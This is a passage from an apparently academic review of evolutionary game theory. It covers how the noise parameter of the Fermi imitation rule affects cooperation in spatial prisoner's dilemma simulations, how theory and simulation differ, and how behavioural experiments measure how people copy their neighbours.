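In the simulations described so far, the researcher fixed K. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov, 2009), each player has her own K and can copy a neighbour's. A player who revises calculates one copying probability from the payoff difference and her own K. She then makes two independent draws with this probability, one to decide whether she copies the neighbour's strategy and one to decide whether she copies the neighbour's K. The starting values of K usually lay between 0.001 and 2.

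On the square lattice, all players ended up with the same K, even where cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. This value was close but not identical to the one that gives the most cooperation when all players share it. On lattices with more than 200 players per side, the final K did not depend on the starting arrangement. Players compare only payoffs, so a K that sustains cooperation nearby presumably spreads because the players who use it earn more.

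This happens only if some of the starting values of K allow cooperators to survive. If all of them are too low or too high, cooperators die out, every payoff becomes zero, and the remaining values drift as in the voter model.

On the kagome lattice, the lowest available K took over when T was above about 1.18, as expected, because T_c falls as noise increases. Below that, the outcome depended on which values of K were present at the start. At T = 1.17, the frequency of cooperation has two shallow peaks, one near K = 0 and one at a higher K. A population that started near zero stayed there if K changed only by small mutations, but the higher K took over if some players had it from the start. Copying can therefore leave a population with a K that a better value would replace if it were present.

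### Which values of K researchers use

No value of K is standard. K = 0.1 is common in simulations where R = 1, but other studies use K = 1. Two recent papers illustrate how researchers differ in choosing K and in testing whether it matters.

*Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (Pereda and Muller, 2026) uses K = 0.1 with summed payoffs on random and scale-free networks of 1,000 players. In its model, watchful neighbours reduce the temptation to defect. The main result is that cooperation rises when more distant players also count as watching. When the simulations were repeated with K = 0.05 and 0.2 at eight settings, the gain in cooperation never changed sign, and its size changed by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average.

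All three temperatures are low, however. Even at K = 0.2, a player copies a neighbour who is one point ahead more than 99 per cent of the time. The test shows that the result does not depend on the exact value of K in this range, but it does not show what would happen if players often copied neighbours who earned less.

Pereda and Muller also compared the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 with proportional imitation, with only direct neighbours counted as watching. The two rules produced similar overall patterns, but the frequency of cooperation differed by 0.07 to 0.13 on average, depending on the network. The difference reached 0.86 at one setting near the temptation at which cooperation collapses, because cooperation falls so steeply there that a small shift in the threshold changes the outcome almost completely.

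In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used K = 1 and also tried 3, 5 and 10. Their players have four neighbours on average and play a donation game whose benefit rises after mutual cooperation. Players are more likely to compare themselves with successful neighbours, and reputation affects copying as well as payoff. More noise led to more cooperation, especially on the square lattice. Zhang, Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust, but the level of cooperation they report still depends on K.

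Mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1 both in Pereda and Muller's model and in the less valuable game in the noise tests of Zhang, Feng and colleagues, so the two sets of temperatures can be compared directly. One runs from 0.05 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 10. Neither includes the values between 0.3 and 0.4 where cooperators on the square lattice and on triangle-free random graphs survive at the highest temptation.

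## Why high-temperature theory and simulations give different verdicts

Near infinite temperature, the Fermi rule works against cooperation on every regular graph. The square lattice is one such graph, yet in simulations with the same rule, cooperators survive there for the whole run. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (2013) notes a similar "apparent contradiction" between pair approximation and simulations on regular graphs. Theorists and simulators usually study different games, define success differently, and take the limits of weak selection and large populations in a different order. Each difference explains part of the disagreement, but none explains why cooperators survive at moderate temperatures, which depends on payoff effects that first-order theory leaves out.

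### The choice of game

Most lattice simulations set S = P = 0, which is milder on cooperators than the donation game. At K = 0.1, cooperators survive in the milder game up to a T just above 1.03, while Hauert and Szabó's threshold for the donation game corresponds to T = 1.021 and S = −0.021. The donation game narrows the range in which cooperators survive but does not eliminate it. If b is 60 times c, for example, cooperators survive in the simulation, while the theory predicts that selection opposes them however large b is. The two approaches therefore give different results even for the same game.

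### What counts as success

Theorists usually ask whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of N is above 1/N, while simulators usually ask whether any cooperators are left after a long run. The same population can meet only one of these criteria.

In a snowdrift game without a network, for example, the payoffs R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.9 and S = 0.1 give a stable mix with 10 per cent cooperators. With 10,000 players, averaged payoffs and K = 1, Assaf and Mobilia's formula gives a wait of more than 10²⁰ Monte Carlo steps before cooperators disappear, so a simulator would report lasting cooperation. But a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of roughly e⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, far below 1/N, so a theorist would report that selection opposes cooperation. Conversely, in the earlier death-birth example with 100 players, selection favours cooperation because a lone cooperator's chance of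 taking over is 1.03 per cent instead of 1 per cent, yet cooperators still die out in about 99 runs out of 100.

*Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) distinguishes four tests based on fixation probabilities. The table adds the two other commonly used measures.

| Test | Cooperation succeeds at intensity β if |
|---|---|
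| Absolute | a lone cooperator takes over more often than at β = 0 |
| Absolute, at the margin | a slight increase in β makes her takeover more likely |
| Relative | a lone cooperator takes over more often than a lone defector |
| Relative, at the margin | a slight increase in β raises the share of time in full cooperation under rare mutation |
| Average frequency | with mutation, cooperators are more common than at β = 0 |
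| Survival | cooperators are still present after a long run |

Close to β = 0, the two absolute tests give the same result, and so do the two relative tests. At stronger selection, all four can give different results. McAvoy and Wakeley used the average frequency in their weak-selection theory, and their simulations at stronger selection were qualitatively similar.

Cooperators can make up a stable 40 per cent of the population and still fail the relative test. In *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, Cox and Durrett (2015) study large lattices of three or more dimensions and call a strategy favoured if its equilibrium frequency is above one half. They show that a strategy is favoured exactly when selection increases its frequency from an even mix.

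Simulations that measure how often cooperators take over come closer to the theory. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* varies β from 0.01 to 100 and records how often this happens. Cooperators could take over only if players differed enough in their number of neighbours, and this was clearest when β was below 1.

### Which limit comes first

Theorists let β go to zero in a population of fixed size, while simulators fix β and make the population as large as they can. In *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) named these two orders of taking limits the wN limit and the Nw limit, where w is the selection intensity, N is the population size, and the first letter shows which limit is taken first. N times w is much smaller than one in the wN limit and much larger than one in the Nw limit.

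Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, formally defined these limits and worked out their consequences for the Moran process without a network. Their simplest case is a mutant with a constant reproductive advantage s. Its chance of taking over is about 1/N + s/2 in the wN limit and about s in the Nw limit. With 1,000 players and s = 0.0001, the exact value is 0.00105, which matches the first formula. With s = 0.01, it is 0.0099, close to the 0.01 given by the second.

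In a game, the order of the limits can also change whether a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. In the wN limit, it does if R + 2S > T + 2P, which is the one-third rule. In the Nw limit, apart from borderline cases, this requires both S > P and R + S > T + P. In both limits, cooperators do better than defectors if R + S > T + P, so the order doesn't affect that comparison.

With a third strategy, the order in which the limits are taken can change which payoffs matter. Jeong and colleagues let players on a ring opt out of a donation game for a fixed payoff g. Under birth-death updating in a large population, cooperators outnumber defectors in the wN limit if b is more than five times c, regardless of g, and in the Nw limit if g is more than twice c, regardless of b. Calculations for 10,000 players confirmed the first condition at Nw = 0.01 and the second at Nw = 100.

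For the prisoner's dilemma without a network, the order does not change the verdict, because T > R and P > S rule out all of these conditions. Cox and Durrett's results suggest that the order does not matter on a lattice either, though in principle it could. They first take an infinite lattice of three or more dimensions, then make selection weak. Under birth-death updating, the donation game still ends in defection. The earlier equation for the Fermi rule on a cubic lattice gives the same result.

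Their theorems do not cover the square lattice, but the question can be answered there by simulation. The simulations use a large N at a fixed K, and at K = 10 cooperators die out once T exceeds 1.002. Theory and simulation therefore agree that at high temperature almost any temptation eliminates cooperation, whichever limit is taken first.

### How long coexistence lasts on a graph

The order of limits matters more for how long cooperators and defectors coexist. Cox and Durrett compare three timescales on a lattice with N players and side length L. A random walk takes about L² steps to spread across the lattice, two walks take about N steps to meet, and payoffs take about 1/β steps to have an effect. On a cubic lattice with a million players, these timescales give three ranges of β.

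| Selection intensity | What happens |
|---|---|
| β far below 10⁻⁶ | the population drifts to uniformity before payoffs have an effect |
| β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ | payoffs matter, but the lattice mixes so fast that one frequency describes all of it |
| β far above 10⁻⁴ | regions can have different frequencies, which spread like heat |

In the third range, the outcome depends on whether selection pulls the population towards a mix. If one strategy wins everywhere, the other disappears in a time proportional to L. If selection favours whichever strategy is rare, Cox and Durrett prove that coexistence very probably lasts for at least

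exp(constant × N β^(d/2)),

where d is the number of dimensions. One can think of the lattice as blocks about 1/√β players wide. Each block tends to return to the stable mix, and its neighbours can restore it if it loses a strategy, so coexistence ends only if nearly all blocks fail together. A million players on a cubic lattice at β = 0.01 form about a thousand such blocks.

The true time may be longer. For a related model of an epidemic, Cox and Durrett also prove an upper bound, whose exponent grows roughly as Nβ. They suspect this larger exponent is correct, which would match the result for populations without a network. The bounds do not specify the constants, so they do not give the number of steps for a particular simulation.

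Their proofs concern birth-death and death-birth updating. The best guide to the Fermi rule on the square lattice is the contact process, a model of disease spread with the same type of transition. Above the epidemic threshold, the contact process survives for a time that grows exponentially with the number of sites. Cooperators and defectors probably coexist for a similarly long time under the Fermi rule when the temperature is below T_c.

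Wang and colleagues show patterns for a lattice of 100 by 100 players under death-birth updating, where the population drifts to uniformity at β = 0.01 but not at β = 0.1. Nβ is already 100 at the lower value, so the change occurs well above Nβ = 1, the point where it occurs in populations without a network. A likely reason is that neutral copying on a square lattice sorts players into large uniform regions, which leaves few links between players with different strategies, where payoffs can affect copying. The two patterns are illustrations and not measured fixation times, so they do not show exactly where the change occurs.

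Cooperation can pass some tests and fail others in the same example. Ohtsuki and Nowak's high-temperature approximation for random graphs also has a version for death-birth updating. With four neighbours and T = 1.7, this version adds 0.33 to S and subtracts 0.33 from T, which turns the game into a snowdrift game with a stable mix of 47 per cent cooperators. Cooperation passes the survival test and, by the one-third rule, the absolute test under weak selection. It fails the relative test because cooperators are in the minority.

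Under the Fermi rule, the approximation lowers S by 0.35 and raises T by the same amount, so it predicts that cooperators would die out in this game. Simulations give the same result, since T_c on the square lattice never comes close to 1.7. Wang and colleagues' patterns therefore show how drift gives way to coexistence, but not how much cooperation to expect from the Fermi rule.

### What first-order theory leaves out

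High-temperature theory replaces the S-shaped copying curve with a straight line, which is a very poor approximation at moderate K. In the lattice game with T = 1.05 and K = 0.3, a cooperator on a straight boundary earns 1.95 more than the defector facing her. The linear approximation puts his probability of copying her at 2.1, an impossible value, whereas the Fermi formula gives 0.998.

The high-temperature theory approximates the Fermi curve with a straight line, on which every point of payoff has the same effect on the chance of copying, so in the donation game a cooperator's gain from clustering and her neighbour's gain from her help cancel. Once the curve bends, the effects of a large payoff lead and several small deficits no longer have to cancel. The theory also takes the arrangement of players from the voter model, where payoffs do not affect the clusters. At moderate K, payoffs change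 the clusters as well as the chance of copying at their edges.

The curvature of the Fermi function is not enough to sustain cooperation on every graph. On a ring in the donation game, a cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour, so she earns at most b − 2c, while the defector earns at least b. The cooperator is therefore behind by at least 2c at every boundary, which gives defectors the advantage at every finite temperature. Changing the temperature K affects only the size of that advantage. On the square lattice, however, cooperators are ahead at some boundaries, so moderate noise can help them.

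Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, measured the combined effect of such local comparisons. They simulated the Fermi rule and recorded how likely the population was to gain or lose a cooperator, averaged over all players, whole runs and many repetitions. Every pair played a prisoner's dilemma, but on a network of 1,000 players with four randomly chosen neighbours each, the population behaved as if it were playing a snowdrift game, in which cooperators increase when rare and decrease when common. On networks with hubs, it behaved more like a stag hunt.

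*How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* reports that networks where players have similar numbers of neighbours are very sensitive to selection intensity (the inverse of temperature, K), while strongly unequal networks are less so. Extending a weak-selection result to moderate K is therefore least safe on regular graphs.

### Exact results at intermediate intensities

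McAvoy, Rao and Hauert calculated fixation probabilities at any selection intensity for two simple graphs, the ring and the star. They first had to choose a function that converts payoff into reproductive success. The common choices are equivalent under weak selection but not at higher intensities.

1. F is never negative.
2. A higher payoff never lowers F.
3. F is continuous.
4. Selection intensity multiplies payoffs before F converts them.
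5. Adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff does not change anyone's chance of winning.

For two competitors, the fifth assumption means that F(u + a)/F(v + a) = F(u)/F(v) for all payoffs u and v and any added amount a. Setting v = 0 gives F(u + a) = F(u)F(a)/F(0), whose only continuous solutions are exponentials, so F must be exp(β × payoff), up to a rescaling of β. If a player and one neighbour compete in this way for the player's place, the neighbour wins with exactly the Fermi probability, so the five assumptions also support the shape of the Fermi curve. The assumptions need not hold, however. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert note that the fifth fails if, for example, individuals below some minimum payoff cannot reproduce.

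On a ring of ten players with death-birth updating, b = 4 and c = 1, cooperators who helped both neighbours passed the relative test at every intensity, whether they gave each neighbour the full benefit or half of it. The closed formula of Jeong and colleagues explains why intensity matters so little here. It shows that in a large population on a ring, selection favours cooperation at any intensity whenever b is more than twice c.

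The result changed when each cooperator gave the whole benefit to one neighbour chosen at random. This makes no difference under weak selection, where only average payoffs matter, but under strong selection defectors took over more often than cooperators. Suppose a cooperator dies and its two neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, compete for the empty site. The defector's other neighbour also defects. If the dead cooperator had split its benefit, the defector would earn b/2 = 2 and the cooperator b − c = 3, so the defector would almost never win at high β. If it had given everything to the defector, the defector would earn 4 and the cooperator at most 3. Replacing random payoffs with their averages can therefore reverse the result when selection is strong.

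The analysis of the star graph used birth-death updating, in which all players compete to reproduce and the offspring replaces a random neighbour of the parent. With ten players, b = 5 and c = 1, weak selection opposed cooperation in every version. Stronger selection gave the following results.

| How cooperators help | Mutants appear anywhere with equal chance | Mutants appear when someone reproduces |
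|---|---|---|
| Full b to each neighbour, at a cost of c each | fails both tests at every intensity | fails the absolute test, passes the relative one at strong selection |
| One b, divided or given to one neighbour, at a total cost of c | passes both tests at intermediate intensities | passes both tests at intermediate intensities |

In the second row, a cooperating hub with a few cooperating partners often receives b from each of them and loses c only once. It reproduces far more than anyone else, and its offspring replace the outer defectors. But to reach that state, a cooperator must reproduce while it still earns less than the defectors around it. This almost never happens if selection is too strong, and if selection is too weak, the hub's later advantage has too little effect. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert call the range between these extremes a "sweet spot".

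With 2,000 players, a divided benefit and mutants that appear at reproduction, a new cooperator's chance of taking over at the best selection intensity was nearly 140 times its neutral value. The neutral value is about one in two million, because almost all new cooperators appear at the hub, where others soon replace them. Even the peak chance, about one in 14,000, is below the 1/N (one in 2,000) for a randomly placed neutral mutant. The result shows that the direction of selection can reverse, but not that cooperation becomes likely.

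In large populations, the chance can peak at two selection intensities. The peak at the lower intensity comes from cooperators who start at an outer position, and the other comes from cooperators who start at the hub. A larger benefit b raises both peaks and moves them to weaker selection. At a fixed intensity, however, the chance falls to zero if b becomes large enough.

Part of this carries over to the Fermi rule. On a star with a divided benefit, the share of time in full cooperation also peaks at an intermediate temperature, as McAvoy, Allen and Nowak found. But under the Fermi rule, weak selection already favours cooperation there, so stronger selection increases an existing advantage rather than overcoming a disadvantage. The size of the effect should also differ from that under birth-death updating, where a rich hub leaves the other players few chances to reproduce. Under the Fermi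 rule, each player gets the same chance to revise, however rich the hub is. The ring results do not carry over, because under the Fermi rule selection opposes cooperation on a ring at every finite temperature.

### Why the middle range is hard to calculate

An exact calculation has to track which players cooperate, and N players have 2^N possible arrangements, or about a million for 20 players and 10³⁰ for a ten-by-ten lattice. Symmetry reduces this number to N + 1 without a network, to N + 1 on a ring that starts with one block of cooperators, and to 2N on a star. Under weak selection, the first-order formula for the donation game involves only pairs of players, so it doesn't require tracking full arrangements. Neither simplification works for a large lattice at moderate K.

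Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015), in *Computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, show that no general method is likely to remove the difficulty. They study birth-death updating and allow players to interact on one network and reproduce on another. With exponential fitness, a mutant on a connected graph always has some chance of taking over, so it is easy to decide whether that chance is above zero. Estimating the chance to within a small error is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A polynomial-time algorithm for this estimate would prove that P = NP.

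The proof uses graphs built to encode hard logical problems, so it does not show that the square lattice is a difficult case. It also does not directly cover the Fermi rule.

Newer theory covers parts of the middle range. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (2025) combines birth-death and death-birth updating for mutants with a constant advantage. It proves that such mutants quickly take over or disappear on nearly all graphs, and gives an efficient algorithm for estimating their chance of taking over. The speed result cannot extend to every game, because a game that pulls the population towards a mix of strategies can make fixation take exponentially long.

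*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) studies games that can change over time. For strong selection, it uses tests on random and scale-free networks of 50 players and describes the outcomes as "increasingly complicated".

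## Experiments that measure how people copy

The temperature K is a free parameter in theory and simulations. To find out which values describe people, researchers pay volunteers to play the game on a small network and record the payoffs each player sees and whether the player then changes action. The results test the Fermi rule's assumptions that people respond to payoff differences and that they change strategy only by copying.

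### From choices to a temperature

If a neighbour earns Δ more than a player, the Fermi rule gives her a probability p of copying him that satisfies

ln[p/(1 − p)] = βΔ.

The left side is called the log odds, and its graph against Δ is a straight line through zero with slope β. Researchers record each decision as 1 if the player switched and 0 if she did not, then use logistic regression to find the best-fitting slope. For example, if players who are €0.40 behind switch 62 per cent of the time, the log odds are 0.49, so β is about 1.2 per euro and K is about €0.83. Researchers often also subtract a constant α from the right side to measure players' reluctance to change when payoffs are equal.

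Δ is measured in money or points, so β has a unit too. Dividing a fitted K by the experiment's R − P makes it comparable with simulations in which R = 1 and P = 0.

Experimenters cannot see which neighbour a player had in mind, so they usually compare her with the best-paid neighbour who chose the opposite action. Under the standard Fermi rule, a cooperator with one defector among her four neighbours compares herself with him only a quarter of the time, so she switches at most 25 per cent of the time. In the fitted version, she always compares herself with him. A fitted K therefore indicates how strongly people respond to payoffs, but it is only a rough guide to the K of the standard rule.

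### Four hundred students on small lattices

The first estimate comes from Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They divided 400 biology students from Kiel, Cologne and Bonn into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, so that everyone had four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. A defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who earned nothing. In each of 25 rounds, each player chose one action to use with all four neighbours, then saw what they and their neighbours had done and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same. In the other 10, players moved to new random positions after every round.

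Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both treatments and declined at a similar rate. Fixed neighbours did not lead to stable clusters of cooperators.

The 15 groups with fixed neighbours provided 5,760 decisions. A single logistic curve fitted to them gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25. The paper gives no unit for β, but its payoffs are in euros, which implies a K of about €0.83. But cooperators and defectors behaved differently, so the researchers also fitted a separate curve for each. The table shows the fitted chances of switching when a defector earns more than a neighbouring cooperator.

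| Defector's lead | Cooperator switches, single curve | Defector switches, single curve | Cooperator switches, own curve | Defector switches, own curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| €0.40 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| €1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The separate slopes are 0.67 ± 0.28 for cooperators and 0.99 ± 0.23 for defectors, both lower than the joint slope. With these payoffs, a defector can trail a neighbouring cooperator by at most €0.20 but can lead by up to €1.60. Players who were behind were therefore nearly always cooperators, and those who were ahead were nearly always defectors. Cooperators also changed action more often, so a single curve fitted to both groups would slope upwards even if nobody looked at payoffs.

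Players also changed action when they had nobody to copy. A defector with four defecting neighbours cooperated in the next round 25 per cent of the time, and a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours defected 28 per cent of the time. The second figure is much less certain because it comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for the first.

A more often quoted figure from this experiment is that 38 per cent of choices at the start did not match the action of the best earner in the neighbourhood. This figure measures departures from always copying the best earner, and the Fermi rule at a high temperature allows many of these. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites it as the share of strategy changes that imitation alone cannot explain, but only the changes in uniform neighbourhoods are impossible under every copying rule.

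Two years later, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, used the same data to compare the two treatments. They let exploration, the experimenters' term for mutation, decline over time. In round t, their chance of switching is

μΓ^(t−1) + (1 − 2μΓ^(t−1)) / (1 + exp[−βΔ + α]),

where μ is the exploration rate at the start and Γ is the fraction of it that remains after each round.

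| | Fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.02 |
| α | 0.45 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.11 |
| μ | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| Γ | 0.954 ± 0.007 | 0.947 ± 0.009 |

The payoff unit for these values of β is probably 10 cents, since a later paper by some of the same researchers lists the payoffs as 3, 0, 4 and 1. With payoffs in euros, the values would be 1.5 and 1.7, close to the earlier estimate of 1.20. Exploration falls from nearly half at the start to about 15 per cent in round 25 with fixed neighbours and 13 per cent with changing ones.

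None of the four parameters differed significantly between treatments. The difference in cooperation was 0.1 ± 1.7 percentage points at the start and changed by 0.1 ± 0.1 points per round, so the experiment would have detected a large benefit from fixed neighbours. One of more than ten comparisons, the intercept in a regression of earnings on cooperation, has a p-value of 0.022. The paper reports it as not significant, and one such value is unsurprising among so many tests.

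Grujić and colleagues then simulated the fitted rules on lattices of 16 and 10,000 players. Fixed neighbours raised cooperation only when players copied the best earner and never explored. When players sometimes explored, fixed neighbours did not raise cooperation under either this rule or the Fermi rule.

### Why exploration matters separately from temperature

Copying cannot change the action of a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate, whatever K is, but exploration can. In a five-by-five block of cooperators on a large lattice, the nine players in the middle have only cooperating neighbours. If each defects with probability 0.28, the chance that all nine keep cooperating for one round is about 5 per cent. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, it would be 91 per cent.

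In the German experiment, a defector who appears inside the block earns €1.60, while the cooperators next to him earn €0.90. They may then copy him and spread defection from within. The temperature affects how readily they copy him but cannot prevent the first defection.

Exploration also turns defectors into cooperators, which keeps cooperation from disappearing. Exploration alone, at the two measured rates, would keep about 47 per cent of players cooperating. Cooperation in the experiment fell below that level because defectors usually earned more and players copied them. The cooperation that remained after 25 rounds is therefore not evidence that clusters protect cooperators.

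At an exploration rate of 25 per cent, about four players in a uniform group of 16 change strategy spontaneously each round, so the rare-mutation formula for the long-run frequency of cooperation does not apply to such groups. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), each revising player changes strategy for outside reasons with probability μ and otherwise follows the Fermi rule. The paper gives an efficient numerical method that works for any selection intensity, so theorists can vary exploration and temperature separately.

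Apparently random exploration may be deliberate. A player surrounded by cooperators earns most by defecting, and one surrounded by defectors may cooperate in the hope that others will follow. In *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025), players sometimes try the opposite action for a while and keep it only if it yields a higher payoff. Such trials would also count as exploration in the experiments, although the players are responding to payoffs rather than choosing at random.

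*The Future of Social Experimenting* (Helbing and Yu, 2010) reports that simulated players earned more on average over 25 rounds when they explored at random, at a rate that fell over time, than when they always copied the best earner. This exploration helped the group, but not necessarily the player who explored. In the experiments, people who cooperated more often earned less.

### A rival explanation based on actions

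People might also ignore their neighbours' earnings and respond only to their own and their neighbours' previous moves. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, found evidence for this with 169 students in Madrid. The students played on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing neighbours, then 58 with a new set of fixed neighbours.

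Cooperation in the first part started above 50 per cent and settled after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 per cent throughout the second part. In the third part, it began at 32 per cent and also declined to roughly the same level as with changing neighbours.

More than 70 per cent of choices matched the action of the best earner nearby. To test whether this was imitation, the researchers kept each player's sequence of actions but randomly shuffled the players' positions on the lattice a thousand times. The shuffled data matched almost as often, and the difference was not statistically significant. Defectors are usually the best earners, so anyone who defects seems to be imitating them. The same test on the German data showed slightly but significantly more imitation than chance would produce, with p-values of 0.001 for fixed neighbours and 0.028 for changing ones. In the Madrid questionnaires,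 nobody reported copying the best earner.

The strongest pattern was that a player's response to her neighbours depended on her own last move. After cooperating, she was more likely to cooperate again if more neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, she was no more likely to cooperate when many neighbours had cooperated, and sometimes slightly less likely. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. In the German data, a straight-line fit gives a player who has just cooperated a 20 per cent chance of cooperating again if no neighbour cooperated and 55 per cent if all four did. For a player who has just defected, the chance of cooperating falls from 22 to 14 per cent over the same range.

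Not everyone behaved this way. In the third part of the Madrid experiment, 91 players were conditional cooperators, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. A simulation in which everyone followed the average moody rule reproduced the level of cooperation but not how much earnings varied between players. Including the different types of player corrected this. *When groups attract* (2026) also cites experiments in which some people learned from success and others from what was common. A single fitted K may therefore average over people who use different rules.

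Moody conditional cooperation can produce what looks like a Fermi curve. A cooperator with few cooperating neighbours earns little, so her payoff is usually far below a neighbouring defector's. If cooperators defect because few of their neighbours cooperated, those who are further behind will switch more often, even if they all ignore payoffs.

Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this explanation in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) by comparing the German and Madrid experiments with one in Zaragoza. A Fermi curve fitted well only in the German data. When they separated those decisions by how many neighbours had cooperated, the payoff difference no longer had a clear effect. Simulated players following the moody rule produced Fermi-like curves, but those following the fitted Fermi rule did not produce the moody pattern. These results favour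 the moody rule as a description of average behaviour. They do not rule out an additional, weaker effect of payoffs, because actions and payoffs are so closely linked in these data.

### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

Changing what players can see is a more direct test. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people in Brussels play 50 rounds in groups of 16 on the same kind of lattice as in Germany. The payoffs were R = 5, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1 points, and each point was worth 2 cents. Five groups saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, while four saw only the actions.

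Switching depended more strongly on payoff differences when people could see earnings, which suggests that payoffs influenced their choices. Each point of payoff difference raised the log odds of switching by 0.064 in the groups that could see earnings and by 0.026 in the groups that could not. When payoffs were equal, the fitted chance of switching was about 29 per cent in both treatments. When a neighbour was 14 points ahead, it was about 50 per cent if earnings were visible and 38 per cent if they were hidden.

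These results support both explanations. People responded more strongly to payoff differences when they could see them, which moody conditional cooperation alone does not predict. But about 40 per cent of the slope remained when neighbours' earnings were hidden, so part of the slope in an ordinary Fermi fit probably reflects responses to actions.

A player's own last move affected her next move much more than her neighbours' actions did. Having cooperated in the previous round raised her chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than three.

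The effect of visible payoffs is less certain than the reported p-values indicate. Grujić and Lenaerts treated the 7,200 decisions as independent, but they came from 144 people in nine groups, whose members influenced each other. They also note that seeing a large payoff gap may provoke an emotional reaction rather than a calculated choice to copy.

Players with more information did not cooperate more. Tests on the distributions of cooperation and earnings showed no significant difference, but a regression on individual decisions showed less cooperation when earnings were visible. The estimated effect is equivalent to a fall in cooperation from 40 to about 32 per cent. Since defectors usually earn more, one would expect better information about payoffs to encourage defection.

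### How the measured temperatures compare with simulations

| Data | K in money | K if R − P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2010 fit | €0.83 | 4.2 |
| Germany, fixed neighbours, 2012 fit | €0.67 | 3.3 |
| Germany, changing neighbours, 2012 fit | €0.59 | 2.9 |
| Brussels, earnings visible | €0.31 | 3.9 |

The temperatures differ when measured in money but are similar relative to the payoffs, at about 3 to 4. People may therefore judge a payoff difference against the scale of the game, though two experiments are too few to establish this. Counting only the extra slope that appeared in Brussels when earnings were visible gives a K of about 6.6.

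These values are roughly ten times the temperature at which cooperators on a simulated square lattice survive the highest temptation to defect. At K = 4, a player copies a neighbour whose payoff is higher by R − P only 56 per cent of the time. Simulations commonly use K = 0.1, at which players copy far more consistently than people did in the experiments.

The measured temperatures are also too low for first-order theory, which requires kβ[b + c(N − 1)]/2 to be much less than one. In the German experiment, where b = €0.30, c = €0.10 and β = 1.2 per euro, this quantity is about 4.3. Even for 16 players, the noise in people's choices is in the middle range, where neither limit is a good approximation.

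### Small lattices, high temptation and short games

Sixteen players may be too few for clusters of cooperators to form. The Madrid lattice was ten times larger, and the Zaragoza experiment used a lattice of 625 players. In all three experiments, cooperation started between 55 and 70 per cent and fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. A second network in Zaragoza, with 604 players who had between 2 and 16 neighbours each, did not raise cooperation either. A weakness of the larger experiments is that the same people played with fixed neighbours first and changing neighbours afterwards, whereas the German experiment compared independent groups.

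The choice of payoffs is a more serious limitation. The table rescales each game so that R = 1 and P = 0.

| Lattice experiment | Players per lattice | Neighbours | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16 | 4 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Zaragoza | 625 | 4 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Brussels | 16 | 4 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

In simulations of the standard Fermi rule on a square lattice with four neighbours, cooperators die out at every temperature once the temptation payoff T is much above 1.07, and a negative sucker's payoff S makes survival harder. The rule therefore predicts that the lattice would not sustain cooperation in the German, Zaragoza or Brussels games, even without exploration. The low cooperation in these experiments is evidence against models in which everyone copies the best earner, but not against the Fermi rule, for which the contrary evidence comes from individual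 decisions.

To show the benefit of a lattice under the Fermi rule, an experiment would need a much lower temptation to defect. Even a payoff of €1.05 for defecting against a cooperator, when mutual cooperation pays €1.00, would probably be too high at the measured temperatures, since the simulated threshold is already below 1.05 at K = 1. The players would also have to explore much less.

Grujić and Lenaerts instead chose payoffs for which the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours. Rand and coworkers had proposed in 2014 that fixed networks support cooperation under this condition. With a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation but observed 30 to 40 per cent. The condition resembles the large-population rule for death-birth updating. For 16 players with four neighbours, the exact weak-selection threshold is 7, so their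 test was less favourable to cooperation than it appears. Cooperation was also low in Zaragoza, where the corresponding ratio was about 5.7, and group size does not explain that result.

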